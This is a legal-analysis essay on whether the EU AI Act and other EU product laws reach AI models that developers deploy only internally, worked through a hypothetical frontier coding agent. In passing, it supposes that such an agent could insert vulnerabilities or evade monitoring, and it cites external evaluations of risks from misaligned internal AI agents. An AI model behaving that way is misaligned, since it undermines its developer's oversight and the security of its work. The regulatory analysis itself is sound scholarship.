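# Placing on the market, own use and internal AI deployment in EU product law

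## What triggers EU product law, and what internal deployment is

EU product law sets the rules that manufacturers, importers and sellers must follow when they supply products in the European Union. It covers toys, lifts, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices, and in the 2020s the EU extended it to software and artificial intelligence. Most of these laws start to apply when a company first supplies a product on the EU market, which is legally called "placing on the market". Some also start to apply when someone first uses the product, which is called "putting into service".

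Internal deployment means making an AI model or system available for use only within the company that developed it. The companies that build the most capable models do this routinely. Staff may use a new model for weeks or months before its release, and the company can decide never to release it. Without a release, nobody outside the company receives the model, so it is doubtful whether the company has supplied a product and therefore whether EU product law applies.

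The main EU product laws that might apply to internal AI deployment are the AI Act of 2024, on AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them; the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, on the security of products with digital elements; the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, on consumer products; and the Product Liability Directive of 2024, on compensation for damage from defective products. Their key terms come from a common 2008 template, written when EU legislators were thinking mostly of physical goods.

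### The New Legislative Framework

That template is the New Legislative Framework, which arose because differing national rules kept goods from crossing borders. The first European response was to write detailed common rules for one type of product after another, which until 1986 required unanimity among governments. In 1985 ministers adopted a lighter method, the New Approach. EU law would set only essential requirements, European standards bodies would write the technical detail, and products made to those standards would be presumed to comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recounts this history in its handbook to product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022).

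The Framework completed this method with two acts in July 2008, and a third followed in 2019:

- Decision 768/2008 is a model text for future laws. It holds ready-made definitions, duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a menu of procedures for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the requirements.
- Regulation 765/2008 governs accreditation, meaning the vetting of the bodies that carry out such checks, and the CE marking that manufacturers put on compliant products.
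- Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on products in trade. Since July 2021 it has replaced the surveillance rules of Regulation 765/2008.

The Decision's provisions bind a company only where a later law refers to them or copies them, and legislators can depart from them if they give reasons. Each product law therefore has its own definitions, so an answer under one law is weak evidence of the answer under another.

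Under EU product laws of this kind, the manufacturer does most of the compliance work before supplying the product. It designs the product to meet the essential requirements, assesses the risks, and carries out the conformity assessment, sometimes with an independent body. It then compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. All of this must be done by the time the product goes on the market, which is why the Commission calls that moment "the most decisive point in time" for applying these laws.

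There are three good reasons to tie duties to supply. The treaty articles behind these laws concern the internal market, so the laws naturally regulate products that enter trade. The date of first supply settles which version of the rules applies, so a product that complied on that date can keep circulating after the rules change. Supply also identifies someone to hold responsible. But only the last two reasons have much to do with safety, and an event other than supply could fix the date and identify someone responsible. A machine that a factory builds for itself can injure workers just as a bought one can, and some older product laws cover own use for that reason.

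Critics inside the EU institutions have faulted the focus on first supply for a different reason. The Commission's 2022 evaluation found that the Framework fits badly with recycling and repair, which may change a product long after its first sale, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission planned to propose a revision in the third quarter of 2026. Its consultation covered digital product passports, the circular economy and conformity assessment bodies, none of which concerns a maker's use of its own product. On 10 September 2026 the Commission was still preparing a draft law on non-compliant imports that included liability for online marketplaces and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

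### Supply and first use

Making available on the market is the widest of the three terms. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Making available on the market* uses the definition from Decision 768/2008, which covers any supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use on the market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

In section 2.2 of the Blue Guide, the Commission interprets "supply" as also requiring an offer or agreement between at least two legal or natural persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right (except intellectual property rights) in a product after its manufacture. The transfer can be a sale, loan, hire, lease or gift, and the product need not physically change hands.

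The need for two persons is the main obstacle to applying these laws to internal deployment, since a company cannot make an agreement with itself. This is less of an obstacle in a corporate group, where the parent and each subsidiary are separate legal persons. In one of the Guide's examples, an EU manufacturer sends a toy to its own distribution branch, and the Commission considers the toy to be on the market from that day, even though the distributor belongs to the manufacturer. However, that branch was going to resell the toy, so it does not follow that a subsidiary which only uses a tool from its parent has received a supply in the same sense.

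Placing on the market is the first making available of a product in the Union. It happens once for each individual unit and not once for each type, so every new printer of an old model has its own date. (This suits printers better than it suits software that thousands of people reach on the same servers.) Section 2.3 of the Guide then lists situations in which no placing on the market occurs. A company does not place a product on the market if it:

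- makes the product for its own use, unless the law in question covers own use;
- makes it in the EU for export to a country outside;
- transfers pre-production units for testing or validation while they still count as being in manufacture; or
- keeps the finished product in stock without yet supplying it.

AI companies can point to the exception for testing as well as the one for own use. The testing exception easily fits a developer that only tests an unfinished model, but it fits poorly once staff rely on the model for their daily work, because the developer no longer runs it mainly to test it.

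A product can be put into service without a buyer. Section 2.6 defines putting into service as the first use of a product within the Union by the end user for the purpose its maker intended. If an employer puts a product into service for employees, the employees' first use counts. Only some product laws contain the term, including those on lifts, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices, and it extends those laws beyond the moment of supply.

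Putting into service looks like the natural way to bring internal deployment into EU product law, but it has two limits. The first use has to take place in the Union. The Commission also does not seem to think that the term covers products made for own use automatically, since it refers to such products "where own use is within the scope" of the law concerned. A legislator who wants to regulate own use is therefore wise to mention it, as the AI Act does in its definition of putting into service.

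### The Blue Guide's conflict over own use

The sixth example in section 2.12 of the Guide makes the exception for own use less clear. In it, a manufacturer of personal computers in the EU supplies some of its own production to its employees. The Commission says the manufacturer has placed these computers on the market because they "are supplied for use on the Union market". The law firm Cooley (2022) pointed out that this new example appears to conflict with the long-standing exception, which the Commission had left in place.

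The exception and the example may be compatible if the purpose for which a product was made is decisive. The exception covers products that a company manufactures for its own use. The computers in the example seem to come from the ordinary production line, and the manufacturer gave a few of them to its staff. On this reading, the law does not cover a tool that a company builds solely for its own staff, but it does cover a product intended for customers as soon as employees in the EU receive it. This would have an odd result for AI. A model that staff in the EU use before a planned release would already be on the market, but a model that the developer intends to use only internally would not be, even if it were more dangerous.

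Another solution is to treat the employees as the second party. Each employee is a natural person distinct from the employer, so a company that hands over computers to its staff can make an agreement with them. This is plausible if staff take the computers home as a benefit, but much less plausible if the computers stay on desks at work, because the employees acquire no obvious right in them. Applied generally, this reading would also leave almost nothing of the own-use exception, because companies can only use things through people.

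Section 2.6 of the Guide counts against a broad reading of the example. It cites products made for own use as going into service without first being placed on the market, which would make no sense if every supply to employees were a placing on the market.

The Commission states in the Guide's opening notice that only the legislation has legal force and that binding interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Guide is still influential in practice. The law firm Cooley reports that market surveillance authorities rely on it heavily. Another firm, Noerr, considers the disclaimer formulaic because officials rarely question the text, and objects that the Commission claims legislative powers it does not have on points such as online sales. An authority that wanted to treat internal use as supply could cite the sixth example, but it would be weak support in court because it is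 a single hypothetical about computers and conflicts with two other passages in the Guide.

### Which of the four laws belong to the Framework

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are Framework laws, with conformity assessment, CE marking and market surveillance. In the AI Act, these apply to high-risk AI systems. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the base of many systems. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces those duties.

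The General Product Safety Regulation is not part of the Framework. It covers consumer products where no more specific EU law applies. It requires businesses to sell only safe products, but does not involve CE marking. The Blue Guide does not cover general product safety, which the Commission addresses in separate *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025).

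The Product Liability Directive is even further from the Framework, because it does not regulate conduct in advance. It lets people who suffer damage from a defective product claim compensation without proving fault. Both laws still use the Framework's vocabulary to define their scope.

| Law | Part of the Framework? | Main event that brings a product within the law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes | Placing on the market or putting into service (AI systems); placing on the market (general-purpose models) |
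| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Making available on the market |
| General Product Safety Regulation | No, shared terms only | Placing or making available on the market |
| Product Liability Directive | No, shared terms only | Placing on the market or putting into service |

Two of the four, then, have no trigger other than supply. For general-purpose models the AI Act has none either.

### Internal deployment in practice

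Lawmakers could once treat the time before release as a development phase with little effect outside the laboratory. Stix and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* to start a discussion of internal deployment as a subject in its own right. They cover only frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones with broad capabilities, and warn that outsiders don't know much of how companies use them. They note that other experts see internal deployment as a possible loophole in laws against large-scale AI risk, but they themselves think that some existing frameworks could in theory cover it.

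Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that the AI system a company uses internally often differs from the version it later releases. The company may configure the internal system differently, gives it privileged access, and applies it to high-stakes work. When a public product misbehaves, users notice and the company often responds, but internal use lacks this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper observe that although these differences suggest a greater need to regulate internal use, companies face few compulsory disclosures about it, and most duties start at external release.

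In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal use as normal before a possible release. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced offensive cyber abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

The practice extends beyond Anthropic. In February and March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information on how it used and monitored AI.

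METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that agents had done significant engineering work at AI companies. METR also concluded that, for risks from misaligned AI, periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model at its public release. This criticism of voluntary practice applies equally to a law whose duties begin at release.

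### Models and systems

Strictly speaking, the staff of these companies use an AI system, not a model. A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the software built around one or more models, with an interface, tools and permissions to act. Recital 97 of the AI Act gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble that helps to interpret the articles but is not binding by itself.

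The difference between a system and a model matters because the AI Act applies different rules to each. Putting a system into service can bring it under the Act, but a general-purpose model comes under the Act only when it is placed on the market. The same piece of internal software may therefore contain a system within the Act and a model outside it.

### The internal agent example

The four laws can be compared by applying them to the same invented case. A developer in the United States trains a general-purpose model with 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The developer does not release the model but builds it into an agent that its own staff use to write code and do research. The case has four variants.

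- In variant A everything stays in the United States: the company, the computers, the staff and whatever the agent produces. No supply and no use takes place in the Union.
- In variant B staff in Dublin also use the agent. There is now a first use within the Union, by employees, for the purpose that the developer intended. If the Dublin office is a branch, it is legally the same person as the developer. If it is an Irish subsidiary, the agent has passed from one legal person to another, and it becomes possible to argue that there was a supply.
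- In variant C the agent stays in the United States but writes code for a product that the developer sells in the EU. European customers receive the agent's work without ever receiving the agent, and any defect or security hole that it leaves in the code reaches them too.
- In variant D the developer releases the model in the EU six months after its American staff began to use it. The release is plainly a placing on the market. The difficulty is the half-year before it, when the same model was already at work and the event on which most of the duties depend had not yet happened.

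## The AI Act: AI systems put into service for own use

Of the four laws, the AI Act deals most directly with own use. Its definition of putting into service includes supplying an AI system "for own use", so a system may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. However, the Act does not mention internal deployment as such, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

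*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed some duties and softened others, but did not change the definitions of "provider", "deployer", "putting into service" and "intended purpose". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

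The most detailed case for covering internal deployment is Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a chapter in a legal commentary. Pistillo calls the question open and finds four routes by which Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, could reach an internal system:

- the developer puts the system into service for its own use in the Union;
- the developer places the system on the market, if that term includes use in its own business;
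- a deployer located in the Union uses the system;
- someone uses the system's output in the Union.

### Putting into service for own use

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, even if the provider is based elsewhere. A provider is a person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One company can be both a provider and a deployer.

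Under Article 3(11), a provider puts an AI system into service by supplying it either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". In both cases, the supply must be for the system's intended purpose. Most of these terms are somewhat difficult to apply when the same company develops and uses the system.

The Act does not define "supply". Pistillo takes it to mean making available, so a developer that gives its staff access to a system supplies it for own use. The best objection is that supply in the Blue Guide's sense requires two persons, so a company cannot supply itself.

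The self-supply objection is weak under Article 3(11) because it is hard to reconcile with the words "for own use". Those words might refer to a company that commissions a system from a contractor and then uses it under its own name. That case involves two persons, and the definition of provider does include companies that have a system developed for them. But the contractor's delivery is already a supply directly to the deployer, so "for own use" would add nothing. It would also be strange to regulate a company that hires a contractor and exempt one that builds the same tool with its own engineers. The objection remains strong under laws that only mention making available on the market.

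The Commission seems to agree. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret putting into service as covering in-house development and deployment in the Union, as well as supply to third parties. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission's AI Office now supervises the systems that frontier developers build on their own models, so those developers will encounter the Commission's interpretation first. The 2026 amendment provides weaker support for this reading. It gives the AI Office authority over deployers "when they are also the provider", but that wording would also fit a company that both sells a system and uses it.

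The words "in the Union" are a more serious limit. Pistillo gives the example of a developer whose staff in EU offices have access to the system, but he concedes that it is unclear how authorities will interpret the words. The phrase could refer to the location of the people using the system, the computers running it, or the things it affects.

The most natural test of where a system is used is the location of the people using it. If effects in the Union were enough, Article 2(1)(c) would not need a separate rule for output used there. If the location of the computers were decisive, a developer could avoid the Act by giving staff in Dublin access to servers in Virginia. Under a test based on the users' location, work by staff in the United States on servers there is not use in the Union, and the developer does not put the system into service in the Union. The test is less clear for agents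 that run for hours without instructions. An agent that runs in an Irish data centre and receives one instruction a day from California is arguably operating in Ireland, although nobody there uses it.

The system must also be supplied for its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An internal tool may have none of these documents. Pistillo writes that if a provider intended to deploy a system internally, that is arguably its intended purpose. This is the better view, because otherwise a company could escape the Act by writing nothing down and then arguing that the tool has no intended purpose and so was never put into service.

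A developer that plans to release a system can argue instead that it intends the system for customers and that staff are only trying it out. This is plausible in the first days, but less so as staff start to use a coding agent to write code, just as customers will. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's description of deploying several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". In a rollout like this, the change from testing to use has no obvious date. The Act's research exclusions may protect part of the early period.

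### A broad reading of placing on the market

Pistillo's second route relies on the other trigger in Article 2(1)(a), placing on the market, which requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act does not define that phrase, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation, where commercial activity includes use in the operator's own business. If the same holds for AI, a developer places a system on the market when it makes the system available for use in its own business.

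He finds some support in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But that example concerns models, and the Act has a special rule on when a model that a company builds into its own system counts as on the market.

The strongest objection to this reading is that it gives the Act's two triggers almost the same meaning. As Pistillo admits, the only remaining difference would be that placing on the market requires a business context and putting into service does not. Legislators who wanted that result would probably not have written two definitions and mentioned own use in only one. Pistillo also notes a small difference in wording, as one definition refers to use "on the Union market" and the other to use "in the Union". If staff in Dublin use a tool that never leaves the company, they use it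 in the Union, but it is hard to see how they use it on a market.

The comparison with the Deforestation Regulation is not very helpful either. A company that burns imported wood in its own boiler contributes to deforestation as much as one that sells the wood, so legislators had a specific reason to include own use and did so expressly. In the AI Act, they covered own use through the concept of putting into service. Treating own use as placing on the market would make little difference for AI systems anyway, because an internal system used in the Union already counts as put into service.

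### A deployer located in the Union

Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act applies to deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union", wherever the developer is based. Since a deployer is a user with authority over the system, Pistillo argues that an EU-based developer using its own system is covered, and that the EU staff of a foreign developer could be too.

The part about staff is doubtful, because an engineer in Dublin uses the agent under the employer's authority, so the deployer is normally the company. If the Dublin office is an Irish subsidiary, the company is established in the Union and need not also be "located" there. If the office is a branch of an American corporation, the question is whether the branch makes the corporation "located" in the Union. It probably does, since the corporation has premises and staff there, but the Act does not define the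 term.

A more basic objection is that, according to both Freshfields and Pistillo, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices describe use as happening after a system has been placed on the market or put into service. If so, a deployer cannot "use" a system that has gone through neither step, and this route works only where one of the first two has already succeeded.

The route also leads to fewer duties, because a company that is only a deployer does not have to design the system safely, document it or assess its conformity. In practice, Article 2(1)(b) is most useful when an Irish subsidiary receives the agent from its American parent, so that the parent is the provider and the subsidiary is the deployer.

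### Output used in the Union

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if the system and the people operating it are elsewhere. Under recital 12, output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an internal system abroad to speed up AI research and shares the results with staff in the Union, who use them in their work.

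A developer whose system has only ever run in America can probably still be a "provider". It could object that the definition requires a provider to place a system on the market or put it into service, and that the Act defines both terms by reference to the Union. But this reading would remove providers from a rule that mentions them by name. It would also make an exemption in Article 2(3) unnecessary. That provision exempts systems "not placed on the market or put into service in the Union" if the only use of their output in the Union is for military, defence or national security purposes, which would be needed only if the Act otherwise applied to such systems. Even if the developer were not a provider, it would still be a deployer, since that definition has no territorial condition.

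It is harder to determine how far output can travel and still fall under the rule. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators adopted the rule partly to stop organisations from sending EU data abroad for AI processing and receiving the results back. The rule's wording is much broader. The law firm gives the example of a single AI-generated item, produced in America and shared on social media in the EU, that could bring the original provider within the Act.

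The Commission has since tried to narrow the rule. Its guidelines on transparency state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the obligations. Slaughter and May object that providers still do not know how to show that a use was unforeseeable or unauthorised, because other Commission guidance suggests that restrictions in the terms of use may be insufficient. Foreseeability is easier to judge for an internal system, because the developer controls who receives the output. A developer that decides to send a report to its Paris office can hardly claim that this use was unforeseeable.

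Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), an AI safety organisation's summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's argument, concludes that Article 2(1) contains a "clear-cut rule" covering internal and external systems alike. This conclusion is too confident. The case for applying the Act is strong when staff in the Union use a system in their daily work, and reasonable when the developer deliberately sends output there. None of the four routes brings a system under the Act if the staff, computers and output all stay outside the Union.

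### The duties on an internal system

The AI Act sorts the systems within its scope by the risk of their use, and most uses carry no specific requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimate that 85% of AI systems have no requirements, a figure that dates from the original proposal. The table below compares an internal coding agent with an internal tool that ranks employees, assuming that staff in the EU use both.

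| Duties | Date of application | Coding agent | Tool that ranks employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; new bans on sexual material from 2 December 2026 | Apply, but rarely matter | Apply, including the ban on inferring emotions at work |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; weaker version since 27 July 2026 | Applies | Applies |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | May require marking of generated text | Matters only if the tool generates content or talks to people |
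| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Do not apply | Apply |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | Do not apply | Do not apply |

Article 5 bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, and inferring employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason. Most of the bans cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it, so they also apply to own use. These practices are unlikely to arise with an agent that writes code and runs experiments.

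The bans added in July 2026 could matter more to an AI company. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach these bans without intending such output if the output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Kwon and Casper found that companies often configure their internal systems differently from their public ones. A developer that gives staff in Dublin an image model without its filters could therefore breach the new bans.

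A provider that limits access to a few trained staff would have a partial defence, because recital 12 of the amending Regulation counts usage restrictions among the possible safeguards. Recital 13 also allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban on child sexual abuse material, where national law provides a defence.

The AI Act's literacy duty is light. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since then, they have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and no individual has to reach a specific level. A frontier developer whose engineers built the agent can presumably comply by giving its other staff some training.

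The transparency rules mostly concern people outside the company. A provider must ensure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it is to staff who open the company's own agent. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest, but internal work does not normally involve either.

Article 50(2), by contrast, requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and it contains no exception for content that stays inside a company. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and the Commission has also exempted texts of 200 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word). A research memo written by the agent might therefore need a watermark that only colleagues could ever detect. For most formats, the Commission's code of practice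 requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Slaughter and May point out that advanced text watermarks change which tokens the model chooses. This would be a problem in program code, where a different token can change what the program does, and Article 50(2) does not state whether code counts as text.

The transitional rule for marking shows that the legislators gave little thought to internal systems. It gave providers of systems "placed on the market" before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. On its wording, the rule did not give the extra four months to a company that had only put a system into service for its own use.

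### Coding agents and employee rankings

The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems are those on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. None of these areas covers software development or AI research. The employment area covers systems that a provider intends for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to personal traits or behaviour, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. It clearly includes a tool that ranks employees so that managers can decide whom to promote.

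From 2 December 2027, a company that builds such a tool for its own EU staff will have the duties of a provider and those of a deployer. As provider it must:

- manage the tool's risks and control the quality of its data;
- design it so that people can oversee it and so that it is accurate, robust and secure;
- keep technical documentation and logs;
- assess conformity, affix the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database.

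As deployer, the employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. A private employer usually does not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which mainly applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance.

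Providers can argue that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They must document this assessment before putting the system into service, and they must still register the system. But the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, and ranking people by their performance at work is profiling.

A company might avoid the rules for some time by putting a system into service before they apply. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system put into service before the new date falls under the Act only once its design changes significantly. A ranking tool introduced in November 2027 could therefore stay in use unchanged. This protection is less useful for internal AI tools than for most products, because developers tend to replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model could well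 count as a significant design change.

Purpose distinguishes the two tools, which may run on the same software. Suppose a manager in Dublin asks the coding agent to score the team's engineers by reading their code. If the company adopts this as a regular use, it has changed the agent's intended purpose, and Article 25 treats whoever makes such a change as the provider of a high-risk system. Separating the scoring function from the rest may not solve the problem. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several AI systems that form part of a more complex one as a single system and assess split architectures as a whole. A developer that uses one agent for everything might then have to bring the whole agent up to the high-risk standard because of how its personnel department uses it.

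A coding agent could also become high-risk under Annex III as a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, which could include some data centres. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent built on Gemini models, which the company credits with making its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient. The July 2026 amendment narrows this route by excluding systems used only to optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules computing jobs is therefore excluded, while one that controls a fire suppression system could still qualify.

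Annex III lists uses of AI that affect people's rights and safety in familiar settings, regardless of how capable the system is. The Act therefore regulates a tool for deciding promotions strictly and a frontier coding agent hardly at all. This is odd if the concern is what the most capable systems might do, since an agent with access to a company's code and training runs could insert vulnerabilities or evade monitoring. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding AI research or software development would probably require new legislation.

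### The internal agent in variants A to C

In variant A, where everything stays in the United States, the developer does not put the agent into service in the Union, no deployer is located there, and nobody there uses its output. Even on the broad reading, the agent is not placed on the market, because nobody uses it on the Union market. The AI Act therefore does not apply to the agent, however capable or dangerous it is.

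In variant B, staff in Dublin use the agent too, and the agent is very likely within the Act. Whether the Dublin office is a branch or a subsidiary makes little difference, because Article 3(11) covers both arrangements. If it is a branch, the developer supplies the agent for own use in the Union. If it is an Irish subsidiary, the parent supplies the agent for first use directly to a deployer. The distinction might matter under laws that depend on a supply between two persons.

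The case is harder if one American engineer opens the agent on a work trip to Paris. The engineer has used it in the Union, but the developer did not supply it for use there, so one trip probably does not amount to putting the agent into service.

The duties in variant B are those in the table for a coding agent: some AI literacy measures, possibly watermarks, and compliance with bans that the agent was unlikely to breach. The developer can also end most of these duties by withdrawing access from Dublin, which would be easy for a company with a small European sales team but inconvenient for one with a large research office there. A rule that depends on where staff are located may therefore affect who gets access to internal systems more than how safely developers run them.

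Variant C, where only the agent's code reaches the EU, is the most uncertain. The code is content, and European customers run it as part of the developer's product. The developer planned the sale, so the use is neither incidental nor unforeseeable. That may be enough for the AI Act to apply under the wording of Article 2(1)(c).

One objection is that customers use the product, not the agent's output. The developer used the output in America, where its engineers reviewed the code, changed it and combined it with other code. If AI assistance in making a product always counted, a foreign carmaker that designed a door handle with AI would be subject to the Act whenever it sold a car in Europe. That would go far beyond the aim of preventing companies from moving AI processing abroad. The objection is strongest where people substantially rework the code, and weaker where the agent writes and ships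 updates with little human involvement, because customers then receive much the same code as the agent produced.

Even if the Act applies in variant C, it imposes few requirements on the agent. By contrast, if the developer ranked its Dublin staff with a system that ran only in California and sent the results to managers in Dublin, those managers would use the output in the Union. The system would be high-risk, and from December 2027 the developer could not avoid the employment rules by keeping the software in America.

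### Own use and the underlying model

This suggests that own use by itself adds few duties for a frontier system. It matters mainly because of recital 97, under which a developer that builds its own general-purpose model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Providers of the most capable models have much heavier duties than providers of a coding agent, including duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

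The recital applies only if the system is made available on the market or put into service. An agent that is within the Act only because someone uses its output in the Union, as in variant C, meets neither condition, so its model would stay outside the Act. For frontier models, own use in the Union therefore matters much more than the broader rule on output.

The claim does understate one effect of own use, the AI Office's right to investigate. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. In variant B this would cover both the American developer and an Irish subsidiary. The Office can also order access to such systems and explanations of them, require companies to keep data, and inspect premises in the Union. It can fine a company for breaching any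 provision that applies to the system, including provisions, such as the literacy duty, that are not in the Act's ordinary list of offences. Companies that refuse to cooperate face periodic penalties of up to 5% of their average daily worldwide turnover.

The Office has these powers to enforce the Act's duties, so it could not use them to impose general safety standards on a coding agent. But it could ask what the agent does and who uses it, at least to check whether any of its uses are high-risk or prohibited. Even such questions would be a considerable change for a system that nobody outside the company has seen.

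## The AI Act: general-purpose models that are never released

Own use can bring an AI system under the AI Act, but Article 2(1)(a) covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place a model on the market. The definition of provider has the same limit for models. The rules on deployers in the Union and on output used there do not mention models.

On the wording of the articles alone, a developer that uses its own model and never supplies it to anyone has no duties as a model provider. This matters because the Act's heaviest duties for frontier AI concern the model. Providers of any general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Article 53). Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54). If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate it with adversarial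 testing, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

The main argument for extending these duties to internal models relies on the Act's preamble.

### Recital 97

*Recital 97* separates general-purpose models from AI systems, and four of its sentences bear on internal use:

- The duties of model providers apply once they have placed the model on the market.
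- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". This can be called the integration rule.
- "In any case", the duties should not apply if the provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are "not essential" for supplying others with a product or service and that the model's use does not affect people's rights. This can be called the internal-process exception.
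- Considering their potential for harm, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

Under the integration rule, own use can trigger the duties on models. If staff in Dublin use the internal agent, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The internal-process exception removes these duties only if both of its conditions are met.

The sentence on systemic risk comes directly after the exception and gives a reason for treating dangerous models more strictly, so it most naturally means that the exception does not cover them. A developer might argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply anyway, but that would leave the sentence with no effect. On the natural reading, the exception can cover a modest internal model but not one trained with 10^26 operations. But the sentence cannot by itself extend the obligations to a model that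 nobody has placed on the market, because Article 55 is still addressed only to providers.

### The Commission's guidelines

Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve people outside the company, such as customers who reach the model through a cloud service or a mobile app. In the ninth, a company uses a model in internal processes that are essential for supplying others with a product or service or that affect people's rights in the Union.

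The Commission has turned the internal-process exception into a test for when a model is on the market. The recital says that the duties do not apply if the process is inessential and nobody's rights are affected. The Commission's guidelines infer that the model is on the market if the process is essential or somebody's rights are affected. This does not follow from the exception alone, because exempting some cases from a duty does not impose the duty on the rest. Another rule has to impose it, and for internal models only the integration rule, which the Commission repeats in paragraph 56, could do so.

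The ninth example is also broader than the integration rule, because it requires neither a system nor a first use in the Union. Read literally, it might cover a model that is kept in California but used to help make a product for third parties. Paragraph 54 limits this by requiring readers to interpret the examples case by case, in line with the Act's definitions and the Blue Guide. That reference is awkward for the Commission, because the Guide's own-use exception applies unless the law in question covers own use, and the articles of the AI Act do not cover own use of models.

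Paragraphs 57 to 59 deal with models that one company supplies to another. If a developer first makes its model available to another company in the Union, it has placed the model on the market. If it does so outside the Union, and the other company then puts a system containing the model into service in the Union, the model counts as placed on the Union market at that point. The developer is the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union. If it has, the company that built the system becomes the provider.

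The guidelines do not discuss corporate groups, but this reasoning could apply to an American parent that gives a bare model to its Irish subsidiary. If the parent forbids European use and the subsidiary puts the model into service in Dublin anyway, the subsidiary would have the duties. The Commission says it wants all general-purpose models used in the Union to comply with the Act. That aim is a reason to cover internal models, since it concerns use and not sale.

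The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* repeats the example of internal processes, so the example was probably intentional.

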